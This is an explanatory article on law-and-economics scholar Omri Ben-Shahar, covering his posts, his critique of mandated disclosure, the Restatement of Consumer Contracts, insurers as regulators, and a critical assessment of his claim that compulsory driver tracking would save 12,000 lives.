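# Omri Ben-Shahar: career and work in law and economics

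## Who is Omri Ben-Shahar, and what posts has he held?

Omri Ben-Shahar is a lawyer and economist at the University of Chicago Law School who writes on contracts, consumer protection, insurance and the regulation of personal data. His field is law and economics, which studies the incentives legal rules create and their costs and benefits. Much of his work concerns common agreements that hardly anyone reads, such as loan papers and website terms. He often concludes that a rule meant to protect the weaker party does little for that party or leaves it worse off.

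He co-wrote a 2014 book against mandated disclosure, the legal duty to give people information before they decide. He was a reporter, or principal drafter, of the American Law Institute's Restatement of consumer contract law, a summary of judge-made law for courts to consult. A later book proposes legal rules that vary from person to person. *Fear of Data*, on privacy regulation, is forthcoming. His *Other Publications* list at the University of Chicago includes Forbes columns from 2017 and 2018 on flood insurance after Hurricane Harvey, airline seat space, restaurant hygiene grades and data breaches.

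### Education and early posts

Ben-Shahar earned a BA and an LLB from the Hebrew University in 1990 and clerked at the Supreme Court of Israel. He completed doctorates in economics and law (the SJD) at Harvard in 1995, according to his biography at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. He was then an assistant professor of economics and law at Tel Aviv University. He also sat on Israel's Antitrust Court, though the published biographies give no dates for this.

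His articles from these years are mostly about crime and accidents, though he later wrote mainly about contracts. In 1995 he wrote one with Alon Harel on how the law should encourage people to guard themselves against crime. Others deal with criminal attempts and whether courts should judge a product's safety by what people learned only after it was sold.

His next post was at the University of Michigan Law School, though sources differ on when it began. A biography at the University of Oxford lists him at Tel Aviv from 1995 to 1998 and at Michigan from 1998 to 2008. *Faculty* (1999), a report in the Michigan law school's magazine, lists him among eight scholars who had accepted posts over the past year and describes him as coming from Tel Aviv. The magazine is the better evidence because it appeared at the time, and it suggests that his permanent appointment dates from 1999. A visit or an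 offer in 1998 would explain the difference, but that is a guess.

At Michigan he became the Kirkland & Ellis Professor of Law and Economics and ran the Olin Center for Law and Economics. The center is named after the Olin Foundation, which funded law and economics at leading American law schools, including Michigan. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* describes the foundation's reasoning that if the subject became established at the top schools, the others would feel they had to teach it too.

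The International Center for Law & Economics calls Ben-Shahar the founder of the Michigan centre and its director from 1999 to 2008. Leiter Reports' *Ben-Shahar from Michigan to Chicago* (2008), a post on a blog about academic life, called him only its director when he accepted Chicago's offer in April 2008. The directorship is therefore secure. The only evidence that he founded the centre is a single short biography, of the kind that usually comes from its subject, although the 1999 start date is consistent with it.

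Ben-Shahar also found collaborators at Michigan, including Carl Schneider, a specialist in law and medicine who was already on the faculty when Ben-Shahar arrived. The two later wrote a book on disclosure.

### The Chicago chairs

Ben-Shahar joined the University of Chicago in 2008 and has held three titles there. By October 2011 he was the Frank and Bernice J. Greenberg Professor of Law. By February 2013 he held a new chair for work in corporation law, securities law or law and economics, created in 2012 through a bequest from Leo Herzel, a 1952 graduate of the Law School, and his wife Eileen. The university named him the Leo and Eileen Herzel Distinguished Service Professor, effective 1 January 2024 (UChicago News, 2024).

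According to the University of Chicago Law School's faculty list in November 2026, he still holds that chair and is also Kearney Director of the Coase-Sandor Institute for Law and Economics. He has also edited the *Journal of Legal Studies*, one of the field's main journals, and two collections on contract law, *Boilerplate* (2007) and *Fault in American Contract Law* (2010).

### The Coase-Sandor Institute

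The institute is the largest thing he has built. The Law School launched it on 11 October 2011 as the centrepiece of a programme called Law and Economics 2.0, with Ben-Shahar as its first director. According to the UChicago News report of the launch, it brought together 34 faculty members, and the wider programme had $1 million a year to spend. The plan had five parts:

- spreading law and economics abroad
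- training judges
- supporting experiments
- joint research and teaching with the university's business school and economics department
- a combined law degree and economics doctorate

The institute has had its present name since February 2013. Richard Sandor, an economist who designed markets in financial futures and carbon permits, and his wife Ellen became the principal donors to a $10 million endowment, though later accounts attribute the whole sum to them. They gave the money in honour of Sandor's mentor, Ronald Coase, and the institute was named after both men.

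Coase's article "The Problem of Social Cost" is one of the founding works of law and economics. For example, a factory's smoke might dirty a neighbouring laundry. Coase reasoned that if the two owners could bargain at no cost, they would settle on whichever arrangement was cheaper overall, whether the law gave the factory a right to smoke or the laundry a right to clean air. The law would determine only who paid whom. In practice, bargaining is expensive and people lack information, so the choice of rule does affect what happens. Most of the field consists of working out the effects of particular rules.

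The institute funds research, runs conferences and a working-paper series, and sends young scholars to present their work. For eight years it held a Summer Institute, a two-week course in law and economics for academics. More than 500 people from 26 countries attended, according to UChicago News' *Coase-Sandor Institute for Law and Economics celebrates decade of impact*. One of them, Zhuang Liu of Hong Kong University, said at the anniversary gathering that scholars trained at Chicago had used very large collections of judicial decisions to study the Chinese courts, a kind of research that was new to China.

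Ben-Shahar singled out the data laboratory. It employs research assistants specially trained in large datasets, who help law professors design and carry out empirical studies. He said that no law school had had one before and that demand for it kept growing.

The university's other measure of success, its count of 1,262 publications by the institute's affiliated faculty in about ten years, is weaker. Many of those professors were publishing steadily before 2011, so it is unclear how much of the work would have appeared anyway. The summer course and the laboratory are easier to credit to the institute because neither would have existed without it.

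At the same anniversary, in 2024, Ben-Shahar said that machine learning had great potential for understanding law, but he worried about who would be able to use it, since most law professors have no training in computer science or statistics. He proposed hiring statisticians for the laboratory and paying for joint work with the computer science department. In an article from the University of Chicago Law School, he also complained that public discussion of AI dwells on the risks and leaves out how it might improve the law, such as through traffic fines scaled to the driver's salary or predictions that help judges keep fewer people waiting in jail.

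### Law and economics at work: the duress article

Ben-Shahar's early article "The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats" appeared in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2004. He wrote it with Oren Bar-Gill, his most frequent co-author, who has taught at New York University and Harvard. Duress is the doctrine that lets people out of agreements they made under an improper threat. The article is about the threat not to deal. A common example is a supplier who demands more money in the middle of a job.

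The numbers in this example do not come from the article. A supplier agrees to build a machine for a factory for $100,000, payable on delivery. Halfway through, the supplier demands $130,000 and threatens to stop work. Another firm would charge $170,000 to finish the machine in time, so the factory's owner agrees, takes delivery, and then refuses to pay the extra $30,000, claiming duress.

A court would traditionally ask whether the threat was wrongful and whether the victim had a reasonable alternative. The factory's only alternative was very expensive, so its claim looks good. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar ask instead whether the supplier would really have carried out its threat.

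That depends on what each course would have cost the supplier. If it quits, it owes the factory $70,000 in damages, the difference between the new firm's price and the old one. But suppose it is nearly insolvent and lawsuits are slow, so it expects to pay only $20,000. The table shows its gain or loss from that point on, leaving out money already spent.

| Supplier's choice | Finishing now costs $140,000 | Finishing still costs $80,000 |
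|---|---|---|
| Finish at the old price of $100,000 | loses $40,000 | gains $20,000 |
| Walk away | loses $20,000 | loses $20,000 |
| Finish at the new price of $130,000 | loses $10,000 | gains $50,000 |

In the middle column, the price of materials has jumped. The supplier would lose less by quitting than by finishing at the old price, so its threat to quit is credible. If paid $130,000, it would rather finish. The factory also gains, because it pays $130,000 instead of a net $150,000 ($170,000 to the other firm, minus the $20,000 it would recover).

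Now suppose that the courts always cancel such price increases. The supplier knows that the factory can take the machine and then refuse to pay the extra $30,000, so it walks away. The factory ends up $20,000 worse off because a doctrine meant to protect it stops its owner from making a binding promise that the owner wanted to make.

In the right-hand column, by contrast, costs have not changed, and the supplier makes money at the old price and would only hurt itself by quitting. Its demand is a bluff, which works only if the factory's owner cannot see the supplier's books. A court should cancel the increase here because the supplier will finish the job anyway, and enforcing the increase would only reward bluffing.

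Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar therefore argue that a court should enforce the new price if the threat was credible and strike it down if it was not. How few choices the victim had, an important part of the traditional test, does not decide the case.

A critic may fairly reply that the solution is to enforce damages more effectively, since the supplier's threat was credible partly because the courts were weak. If the supplier had expected to pay the full $70,000, quitting would have cost more than finishing, even after the jump in costs, and the threat would not have been credible. Another good reply is that if suppliers know they can reopen a price whenever finishing becomes painful, some will win jobs by bidding too low, or keep few assets so that nobody can collect from them. The rule then helps the factory that is already stuck but harms the next one to sign a contract. Judges would also need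 to reconstruct the supplier's costs and expected liability on the day of the demand, which is much harder than asking whether the buyer could have gone elsewhere.

How much these replies matter depends on facts that cannot be derived from a model, especially how often mid-contract demands follow a real change in costs. They do not change the central point that cancelling the deal afterwards does not help the victim if the threat was real and nothing could have deterred it. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar extended the argument to coercion more generally in "Credible Coercion" (2005).

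### Subjects and collaborators

Most of his work is co-authored. The dates below show when he was publishing on each subject and come mainly from his own list of articles, the University of Chicago's *Published Articles*.

- **1995–1996:** precautions against crime, and criminal attempts, with Alon Harel
- **2000:** secrecy in contract disputes, with Lisa Bernstein
- **2001:** money spent in reliance on a deal before anyone signs it, with Lucian Bebchuk
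- **2003–2009:** negligence, duress, plea bargains and deliberate breach of contract, with Oren Bar-Gill
- **2006:** standard terms in car-production contracts, with James J. White
- **2011:** the right to withdraw from a contract, with Eric Posner
- **2011–2015:** mandated disclosure, with Carl Schneider
- **2012–2016:** insurers as private regulators, and subsidized weather insurance, with Kyle Logue
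- **2012–2023:** the Restatement of consumer contracts, with Oren Bar-Gill and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler
- **2016:** an experiment on simpler privacy notices, with Adam Chilton
- **2016–2021:** personalized law, with Ariel Porat
- **2017:** surveys as a way to interpret contracts, with Lior Strahilevitz
- **2019:** data pollution, his term for the harm that the use of personal data does to outsiders, on his own
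- **2023:** the interests of people outside a contract, with David Hoffman and Cathy Hwang

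## Does he think consumers are protected by being told more?

Ben-Shahar mostly thinks that telling consumers more does not protect them. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), he and Schneider argued that mandated disclosure chronically fails. They expanded the argument into a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), and concluded that lawmakers should abandon mandated disclosure, or at least presume against it.

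They objected to laws that require people such as lenders and doctors to hand over a standard package of facts, but they did not deny that information can help people decide. They found several hundred such laws in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois. They did not test these laws themselves, and relied for evidence of failure on other people's studies, especially of consumer credit, consent to medical treatment and standard-form contracts.

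### Why lawmakers like disclosure, and why it fails

Mandated disclosure is appealing because better information ought to make unequal dealings fairer, such as those between someone taking out a first mortgage and a broker who arranges mortgages every week. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote that disclosure fits all ideologies and that companies prefer it to other forms of regulation, so legislatures sometimes pass disclosure laws unanimously.

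When a disclosure law disappoints, lawmakers tend to blame the drafting and try again. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 and simplified it in 1980 because people found the forms obscure. The same complaints returned after the 2008 financial crisis. In *TMI?* (2015), a review of their book, Ryan Bubb writes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider see this record as a sign that mandated disclosure can't be fixed.

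A disclosure helps only if lawmakers, firms and readers all do their part. Lawmakers have to pick a problem that information could solve, demand enough information to reveal the risks but not more than anyone can manage, and write the rule clearly. Firms have to work out what the rule means, gather the facts and present them fairly, sometimes against their own interest. Readers then have to notice the document, read it, understand it and apply it to a choice they may never have faced before.

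Ben-Shahar and Schneider are most pessimistic about the readers. Many people lack the reading or arithmetic skills the documents require. Others would rather not decide. In one study cited in the book, half of the patients wanted their doctor to choose the treatment. Even Richard Posner, a federal judge and a leading figure in law and economics, recalled of his home loan papers, "I didn't read, I just signed." Ben-Shahar and Schneider think signing without reading is sensible.

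Whether a disclosure works depends on how many things must go right, as well as how likely each one is. In a hypothetical case where seven independent things must go right and each has an 80% chance, all seven go right only about 21% of the time.

Better drafting cannot solve what the authors call the accumulation problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, designed a clearer mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests. But that form is one of at least 50 that a borrower receives when signing for a real mortgage, often totaling more than a hundred pages. No single agency has the power to reduce the number of forms. The authors compare people's attention to a common pasture, since each lawmaker uses up a little more of it with no reason to think about the others.

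They also doubt that complicated choices can be boiled down. The annual percentage rate, or APR, expresses the cost of a loan as one number, and it works for comparing several thirty-year loans at fixed rates. It does not tell a borrower whether to accept a higher rate in return for lower monthly payments, or whether to take a cheaper loan that carries a penalty for early repayment. (Ben-Shahar's later work on personalized law takes up the idea of fitting disclosures to the individual reader.)

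### The case for disclosure

All this assumes that disclosure works by informing the people who read it. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguished that purpose from a second one, giving sellers a reason to improve what they sell. An essay in The Regulatory Review's series on the book gives examples. After Medicare, the American public health insurer, posted ratings of dialysis centres, death rates fell at the badly rated ones, although the ratings did not change overall patient numbers. When a law made water utilities report contaminants, the large ones cut their violations by 30 to 44%, though their customers had little ability to switch supplier.

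Short, simple disclosures have also had some success with buyers. Bubb cites a study of Los Angeles in which food-borne illness fell by 20% after restaurants had to post hygiene grades. In another, posting calorie counts on the menu cut the calories in the average Starbucks purchase by 6%. His best example is salad dressing. Before 1990s labelling rules took effect, makers of low-fat dressing usually printed the fat content and makers of high-fat dressing usually did not. Shoppers could have inferred that unlabelled dressings were high in fat, but apparently many had not, because sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly once labels became mandatory.

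Ben-Shahar and Schneider knew about the Los Angeles grades, but they also cited a later study of San Diego, where nearly every restaurant got an A, and New York, where a restaurant's score in one year poorly predicted its later scores. They concluded that consistent and accurate grades are hard to produce. Bubb replies that the useful question is what Los Angeles did right. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had also acknowledged in 2010 that disclosure might make firms behave more efficiently, but they thought its costs in money, effort and time generally far outweighed the benefits. Showing that would require adding up the costs and benefits of each law, which is roughly what Bubb recommends instead of a presumption for or against disclosure.

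Bubb has the stronger argument here. The successful disclosures mostly involve a single grade or number, or a public report that embarrasses the supplier, and there is little reason to presume against more rules of that kind. The book is much more convincing about long documents on complicated choices, which make up most of the disclosures that borrowers and website users receive.

### The experiment on privacy notices

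Ben-Shahar tested simplification in a study with Adam Chilton, a colleague at Chicago. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), they had a market research firm run an online survey that asked people about risky sexual behaviour. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the survey falsely claimed to support research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases.

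Except for a control group, which saw a blank screen, each respondent saw one of six versions of a privacy notice. All six described the same policy, but the drafting ranged from following none of the recommended "best practices" to following all of them. Those practices included clear titles, concrete examples, active language, good organization and a readable font. The formats tested also included a short warning box, like the Nutrition Facts panel on American food.

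They measured how well people understood the notice, how much personal information they were willing to reveal and what rights they thought they had. The simpler formats had "little or no effect" on any of these. The contents didn't seem to affect how satisfied people were either, even though the best-practice notice told them plainly that the researchers would sell their data, give it to insurers and not lock it up. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton said, and this included people who had seen a blank screen.

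Ben-Shahar and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data. Ben-Shahar had already published a book predicting this result, and they told colleagues they worried that readers would be suspicious if the experiment confirmed his prediction. The early draft makes it harder to suspect them of changing the question to fit the results. The setting may still not have been a fair test, because people who agree to fill in a survey about their sex lives, apparently for medical research, may be unusually trusting or unusually quick to click past a notice.

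A second experiment, presented at the same 2015 conference, also suggests that telling consumers more does little to help them, but for a different reason. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 American users of email and social media either vague or explicit extracts from Google's and Facebook's privacy policies. Evidence suggested that the participants had read closely, but the explicit wording made no measurable difference to how they viewed the policies. Many thought they had agreed to practices they found highly intrusive, whichever wording they saw.

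Other tests suggest that good design can help. The Behavioural Insights Team (2019), a British organization that applies behavioural research to policy, lists question-and-answer layouts and icons among the techniques that improve understanding of online terms and privacy policies. It reports mixed evidence for shorter text and simpler language. These findings partly support Ben-Shahar's doubts about plain wording, but not the view that format never matters. People may also understand a notice without acting on it.

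His frequent co-author Oren Bar-Gill has a different worry, that a simple disclosure may work and still do harm. Bar-Gill (2021), in *Smart disclosure*, warned that consumers may draw false inferences from a disclosure or give too much weight to the feature it mentions. For instance, a shopper might mistake a label about genetic modification for a safety warning.

### What he told Congress

In November 2017 Ben-Shahar presented his findings to two House subcommittees that were examining algorithms and consumer data. In his written testimony, *The Failure of Transparency*, he explained that American law sets few practical limits on what companies may collect, because consumers can waive almost all of them by clicking "I agree". Often a company only has to post its notice prominently. Reading every privacy notice a typical person receives in a year would take 76 full days, according to an estimate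 that was then ten years old.

He advised the members to look for remedies other than disclosure and to begin by identifying the harm. He did not think collecting data was harmful in itself, since most people were happy to give data instead of money for good services. A security breach did harm only if someone used the stolen data for fraud, and he suggested the law might insure consumers against such losses if they had no other cover. This was a narrow view, and by 2019 he was writing about damage to third parties, which a user's consent cannot prevent.

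Ben-Shahar was more confident in his testimony to Congress than the research behind it justified. He said that simplified privacy notices would have no effect on consumers or on the companies collecting their data, but the experiment had measured only the effect on consumers. Some of the best evidence offered by defenders of disclosure concerns its effect on companies. He also described the evidence that disclosure fails as largely uncontested in the literature, although Bubb and others had contested his reading of it two years earlier.

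### The Restatement of Consumer Contracts

Even if lawmakers repealed every disclosure rule, companies would keep writing fine print to protect themselves. In *Less Than I Wanted To Know* (2014), Radin asked whether Ben-Shahar and Schneider thought people who receive bad terms should be on their own. Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola in Los Angeles, agreed in *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that disclosure fails, but she blamed the law for letting companies use it to bind people to terms they would never expect.

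Ben-Shahar addresses fine print most fully in the *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, which he wrote with Bar-Gill and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler of New York University. The American Law Institute appointed the three as reporters in 2012. Its members gave final approval in 2022, and it published the Restatement in 2024.

The central idea is a trade in which businesses can easily make their standard terms part of the contract, and in return courts examine those terms more closely. The reporters called this a "Grand Bargain" in earlier drafts. For example, someone who buys a router and finds the terms inside the box can be bound by them, but only if the seller gave notice before the sale that terms were coming and the buyer has a chance to read them and return the router.

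In this trade, the doctrine of unconscionability is consumers' main protection. Courts usually require both a grossly unfair term and some defect in the bargaining, such as unfair surprise. The Restatement presumes that defect for standard terms, so disputes are mostly about whether the term is unfair.

Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, in *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025), explain that a business can escape the presumption when the term affects a substantial number of consumers' decisions to buy. A gym member who accepts a large exit fee in return for a lower monthly price probably understood the exchange, and competition between gyms will tend to limit the fee. Hardly anyone chooses a gym for its arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Competition does not limit terms like that, so judges need to review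 them. The Restatement also protects buyers from deception. A seller cannot use the fine print to take back a promise made in an advertisement.

This scheme was more protective than a reader of the 2014 book might have expected. As in the duress article, the test depends on the effect of enforcing the agreement rather than on its form.

### Counting cases, and the critics

A Restatement's reporters traditionally work out what the law is by reading the leading decisions of the highest state courts and using their judgement. On several disputed questions, these three reporters also collected every decision they could find from state and federal courts, published or not. They recorded each decision's facts, outcome and reasoning, then counted how often courts in other states, which were not bound by it, had cited or followed it.

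The results surprised the reporters. Contracts teachers had been telling students that courts were split over whether to enforce terms that came inside a product's box, but the reporters found a large and growing majority for enforcement. They also found 35 decisions that treated a company's online privacy policy as a contract and 5 that refused to.

Because the reporters shared their data, other scholars could check it. Gregory Klass, in *The Restatement of Consumer Contracts and Quantitative Caselaw Studies*, reexamined the privacy cases and found "considerably less empirical support" for the draft. He also had doubts about the trade itself. He thought it might be the best courts could do, but that regulators might protect consumers better by writing mandatory terms. He worried that a Restatement would discourage them from trying.

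In *The Faulty Foundation of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2019), Adam Levitin and seven colleagues, including Willis, then rechecked the two largest datasets. One contained cases about businesses that change a contract's terms on their own, and the other contained cases about customers who click to accept. They read all 186 cases without looking at how the reporters had classified them. Martha Ertman gives the figures in a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship.

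| | Changes to terms | Clicking to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the dataset | 88 | 98 |
| Share the critics thought irrelevant | 61% | 46% |
| Cases left | 34 | 53 |

Some of the cases they rejected were disputes between two businesses. Others were decided under a statute, such as a state law letting credit card companies change their terms, and so did not show what judge-made law required. Two of the clicking cases involved no contract. Courts refused to enforce the terms in 11% of the relevant clicking cases, whereas the reporters had found a rate of 2%. Ertman urged the institute to pause the project. State attorneys general and Senator Elizabeth Warren had also written to the institute with concerns.

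Bar-Gill and colleagues reply that the critics' work helped them refine the commentary but did not change the direction of any rule. They counted cases that also involved statutes, and remarks that did not decide the outcome, because they wanted to know how courts reasoned and whether other courts followed that reasoning. They say that even one critic's count for privacy policies was 4 to 1, compared with their 7 to 1, and that no sensible idea of precedent depends on the difference.

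That is a good answer on privacy policies, and also on clicking to accept, since courts still enforced the terms in about nine out of ten of the cases the critics kept. It is much weaker on changes to terms, because the complaint there is that most of the cases did not address the question, and a lopsided count of such cases proves little. Of the 34 cases that remained, 88% involved attempts to force a dispute into arbitration, where federal law favours enforcement, and only one came from a state supreme court. The reporters answer the last point in general terms, saying that new consumer contract law mostly began in federal courts and the highest state courts followed years later.

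### Where the final text fell short

The finished Restatement requires a good deal of disclosure. A business that supplies its terms after the sale must first tell the customer that terms are coming, that there will be a chance to review them, that the customer can end the contract, and that not ending it means accepting the terms. The business must give similar notices if it later changes the terms. The three reporters doubt that any of this protects people, since most already know that purchases come with terms and few will read them. But courts insist on notice, so the reporters "halfheartedly but obediently" restated the rules, adding in the introduction and comments that they almost never work.

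They think judges have a practical reason for insisting on disclosure. Courts used to strike down many arbitration clauses as unconscionable, until a series of Supreme Court decisions made that harder. Lower courts now often reach the same result by holding that the customer never received proper notice, and their opinions discuss font sizes and colour contrast. In those cases disclosure rules help consumers by giving courts a reason not to enforce the clause, rather than by informing customers.

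The reporters expect the help to be short-lived, because companies can easily learn to write notices that satisfy the courts. Conspicuous notices may then make it harder for a customer to argue that a term was an unfair surprise. The Supreme Court decisions are also a problem for the reporters' own plan. The reporters accepted easy assent on the understanding that judges would strike down abusive terms, but judges have the least freedom to strike down arbitration clauses, the reporters' main example of a term that needs policing.

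## Why does he want insurers and lawmakers to use personal data?

Ben-Shahar thinks people take more care when prices and rules are based on their own behavior, which requires data about them. He also argues that consumers mostly ignore the information they are given, so something else has to protect them. He looked first to insurance, and later argued that every car should carry a tracker and that the law should vary from person to person.

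### Insurers as regulators

Economists have long worried that insurance makes people careless, a problem they call moral hazard. Suppose sprinklers would cost a warehouse owner $1,000 a year and reduce the expected cost of fires by $3,000. An uninsured owner would install them, but a fully insured owner paying a fixed premium would not, because the insurer would get the whole saving.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, a specialist in insurance law at Michigan, argued that insurers can solve this problem and sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. The warehouse's insurer could take $2,000 off the premium of any building with sprinklers. The owner would then gain $1,000 by installing them, and the insurer would keep the other $1,000. Because insurers compete on price, they have a reason to look for such savings.

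Insurers have other tools besides discounts. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how landfills are built, and product liability insurers review a manufacturer's designs and warnings. An insurer can require precautions as a condition of cover, exclude some losses or refuse to insure. It also investigates claims, and it can cancel a policy that the customer obtained with false answers.

In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, Ben-Shahar and Logue compare insurance with ordinary regulation. A safety agency has to decide whether every warehouse needs sprinklers. An insurer only has to set a discount for installing them, which an owner can turn down if the building would be very expensive to convert. Unlike the agency, the insurer also loses money if it misjudges the risk.

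Ben-Shahar and Logue extended the idea to consumer protection. Buyers cheated by an online seller rarely sue, but eBay Motors already repaid defrauded car buyers up to $50,000. They thought insurers could sell this kind of protection more widely and refuse to cover purchases from sellers with bad records. Buyers would get their money back, and dishonest sellers would lose customers, without anyone having to read a contract.

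The two authors accepted that an insurer's interests can differ from the public's. For example, an insurer that covers only a driver's own injuries has no reason to discourage heavy cars that do more damage to other people. Their comparison with the sprinkler discount also has a problem, because that discount only gets the owner to do what an uninsured owner would have done anyway, restoring an incentive that insurance removed. To make people safer than they would be without insurance, the insurer has to know something they don't, or charge them for harm to others that they would otherwise ignore. Driving is a promising case because most drivers misjudge their own skill and a crash often hurts someone else.

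### Tracking how people drive

Car insurers traditionally set prices by things like age, marital status, credit score and past accidents. In 2008 the American company Progressive launched a device that recorded how a customer drove. Other insurers followed, and many now use a phone app or the car's sensors. Under these usage-based policies, the insurer turns hard braking, fast acceleration, sharp turns, night driving and sometimes phone use into a safety score that affects the premium. Progressive found that drivers who brake hard more than eight times in 500 miles are 73% more likely to have an accident.

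In *Privacy Protection, At What Cost?* (2023), Ben-Shahar argues that the lives saved by tracking drivers far outweigh the loss of privacy. In an earlier draft, *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, he explains why tracking should change behaviour. Drivers are more careful when they know someone is watching, and beeps and daily scores alert them to mistakes they had not noticed. Most importantly, a better score lowers their premium, so they see the savings each time they pay.

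There is some evidence for the last two effects. In *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017) found that driving improved more in states where insurance cost more and a discount was therefore worth more. Ben-Shahar also cites their finding that drivers who received a safety alert braked hard less often the next day. In a Swedish experiment he describes, researchers paid drivers to accept tracking, and some lost part of the money each time they sped. Those drivers cut their violations by 64%, compared with 15% for drivers who kept the full payment. Unlike the disclosures he attacks elsewhere, this feedback arrives when the driver makes the mistake and has a financial consequence.

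According to Ben-Shahar, California and New York both restricted how insurers could track drivers in 2023. California let insurers use a device to count miles but not to record where or how a customer drove, even if the customer agreed. The rule grew out of Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988. New York allowed tracking, but insurers could use the results only to lower a premium, not to raise it or refuse renewal. They also had to leave texting at the wheel out of the main score, though they could offer a separate discount for avoiding it.

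He finds it hard to see how protecting bad drivers from higher premiums protects consumers. But the insurer that Soleymanian and colleagues studied never raised a tracked customer's rate either, and its customers still drove better. New York's rule may therefore reduce safety less than he suggests, and California's rule is the more serious obstacle.

### From three studies to 12,000 lives

Ben-Shahar's boldest claim, in *Why Fear Data*, an excerpt from his forthcoming book under an earlier title, is that compulsory tracking would save 12,000 lives a year and that the law should require it "just like seatbelts and airbags". More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and 12,000 is 30% of 40,000, a percentage he takes from three studies.

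The first study is by Imke Reimers and Benjamin Shiller. As he reports it, fatal accidents fell by 4.61% when 9% of policyholders switched to tracked insurance. If those drivers produced the whole decline, they must have cut their own fatal accidents by about 51% (4.61 divided by 9). He adds that volunteers are probably safer than average already, which would make the true effect even larger.

The 4.61% fall in deaths and the 9% of drivers who switched were estimated separately, not observed together in one place. In *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (2018), an early version of the study he cites, Reimers and Shiller compared states where insurers introduced tracking at different times. They estimated that each additional insurer offering it reduced the number of vehicles in fatal accidents by 1.6%. Multiplying that by 2.88, the average number of such programmes per state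 in 2014, gives 4.61%. The 9% comes from two surveys taken that year. Reimers and Shiller call dividing the first figure by the second a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Reimers and Shiller did make one very good check, which was to allow for changes in safety in the state where each crash happened. Better road lighting in Alabama, for instance, might reduce crashes there just as tracking arrives, but it would not help Alabama cars driving in Texas. After this adjustment, they still found a decline among cars registered in states with tracking, so it is reasonable to conclude that tracking saved some lives.

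The size of the effect is much less certain. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, used an insurer's own records and found that Reimers and Shiller had dated that company's programme up to four years too early. They also cite an industry estimate that tracking had under 4% of the market in 2014. For 4% of drivers to account for the whole 4.61% decline in fatal accidents, their own fatal accidents would have had to fall by 115%, which is impossible unless the benefit spilled over to other cars. Ben-Shahar's point about safe volunteers makes the decline even harder to explain, because these drivers had fewer fatal accidents to begin with.

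The second study he uses, by Jin and Vasserman, is the best of the three. They followed more than a million customers of one insurer, some of whom accepted tracking for up to six months. They compared the same people's insurance claims during and after tracking, and used untracked customers to account for other changes over time. Claims were 23% lower during tracking. Because the device was in the car for only part of that period, they calculated that full tracking would have lowered claims by about 30%.

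That 30% figure is for claims, most of which don't involve a death, and it applies only to drivers who volunteered to be tracked. Jin and Vasserman warn that people who refuse tracking may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect on all drivers would probably be smaller. Ben-Shahar applies their results to a world where far more people are tracked, which Jin and Vasserman decline to do.

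Ben-Shahar also says that tracked drivers are safer because they have an incentive to drive carefully, not because safer drivers sign up. But Jin and Vasserman found that changes in behaviour explained 64% of the difference in risk between tracked and untracked drivers, and that the rest came from safer people volunteering.

In the third study, Soleymanian and colleagues found that drivers braked hard 21% less often after six months, though Ben-Shahar says it took a couple of months. To estimate the effect on deaths, he assumes that half of the improvement came from lower speeds, then applies a rule of thumb that a 5% reduction in speeding can mean up to 20% fewer deaths. But braking hard 10% less often is not the same as driving 10% slower, and Soleymanian and colleagues didn't measure how the two are related. Their study supports the idea that tracking changes driving, but not an estimate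 of how many lives it would save.

Reimers and Shiller found only a small, statistically insignificant effect more than three years after tracking arrived in a state, and in Jin and Vasserman's data the improvement ended once the device was removed. Early programmes tracked people only briefly, so these results don't count against permanent tracking, but they do suggest that tracking would have to be permanent for the effect to last.

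The figure of 12,000 therefore depends on reluctant drivers improving as much as volunteers, on deaths falling as much as claims, and on the effect lasting for life. None of the studies shows any of these. Compulsory tracking could still be worthwhile even if his estimate is much too high, since a 10% reduction in deaths would save about 4,000 lives a year.

### Privacy and fairness

Ben-Shahar's main answer to privacy objections is that drivers choose to be tracked. Most websites collect data unless the user finds the setting that stops it, but a driver has to sign up for an insurance policy that involves tracking. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, replies that this is "no choice at all" when people who refuse pay more for insurance. Ben-Shahar also cannot rely on consent when he wants tracking to be compulsory.

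He then needs to show that the benefit is worth the intrusion. He doubts that drivers mind very much, and points out that when the Consumer Federation of America blamed slow take-up on privacy concerns, its evidence was a news item quoting one driver. Jin and Vasserman have better evidence. They estimated from customers' choices that the average customer disliked being tracked as much as losing $93. That figure includes the bother and the effort of careful driving as well as the loss of privacy.

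If six months of tracking costs a driver $93, permanent tracking costs $186 a year. For about 235 million American drivers, a compulsory scheme would cost roughly $44 billion a year, or 9% of the half-trillion dollars that Ben-Shahar gives as the yearly cost of crashes. Tracking would have to cut the cost of crashes by at least 9% to be worth imposing on everyone. The volunteers did much better than that, but the threshold still matters, and Ben-Shahar does not consider it. The $93 comes from one insurer's customers in three Midwestern states, so the true threshold could be much higher or lower.

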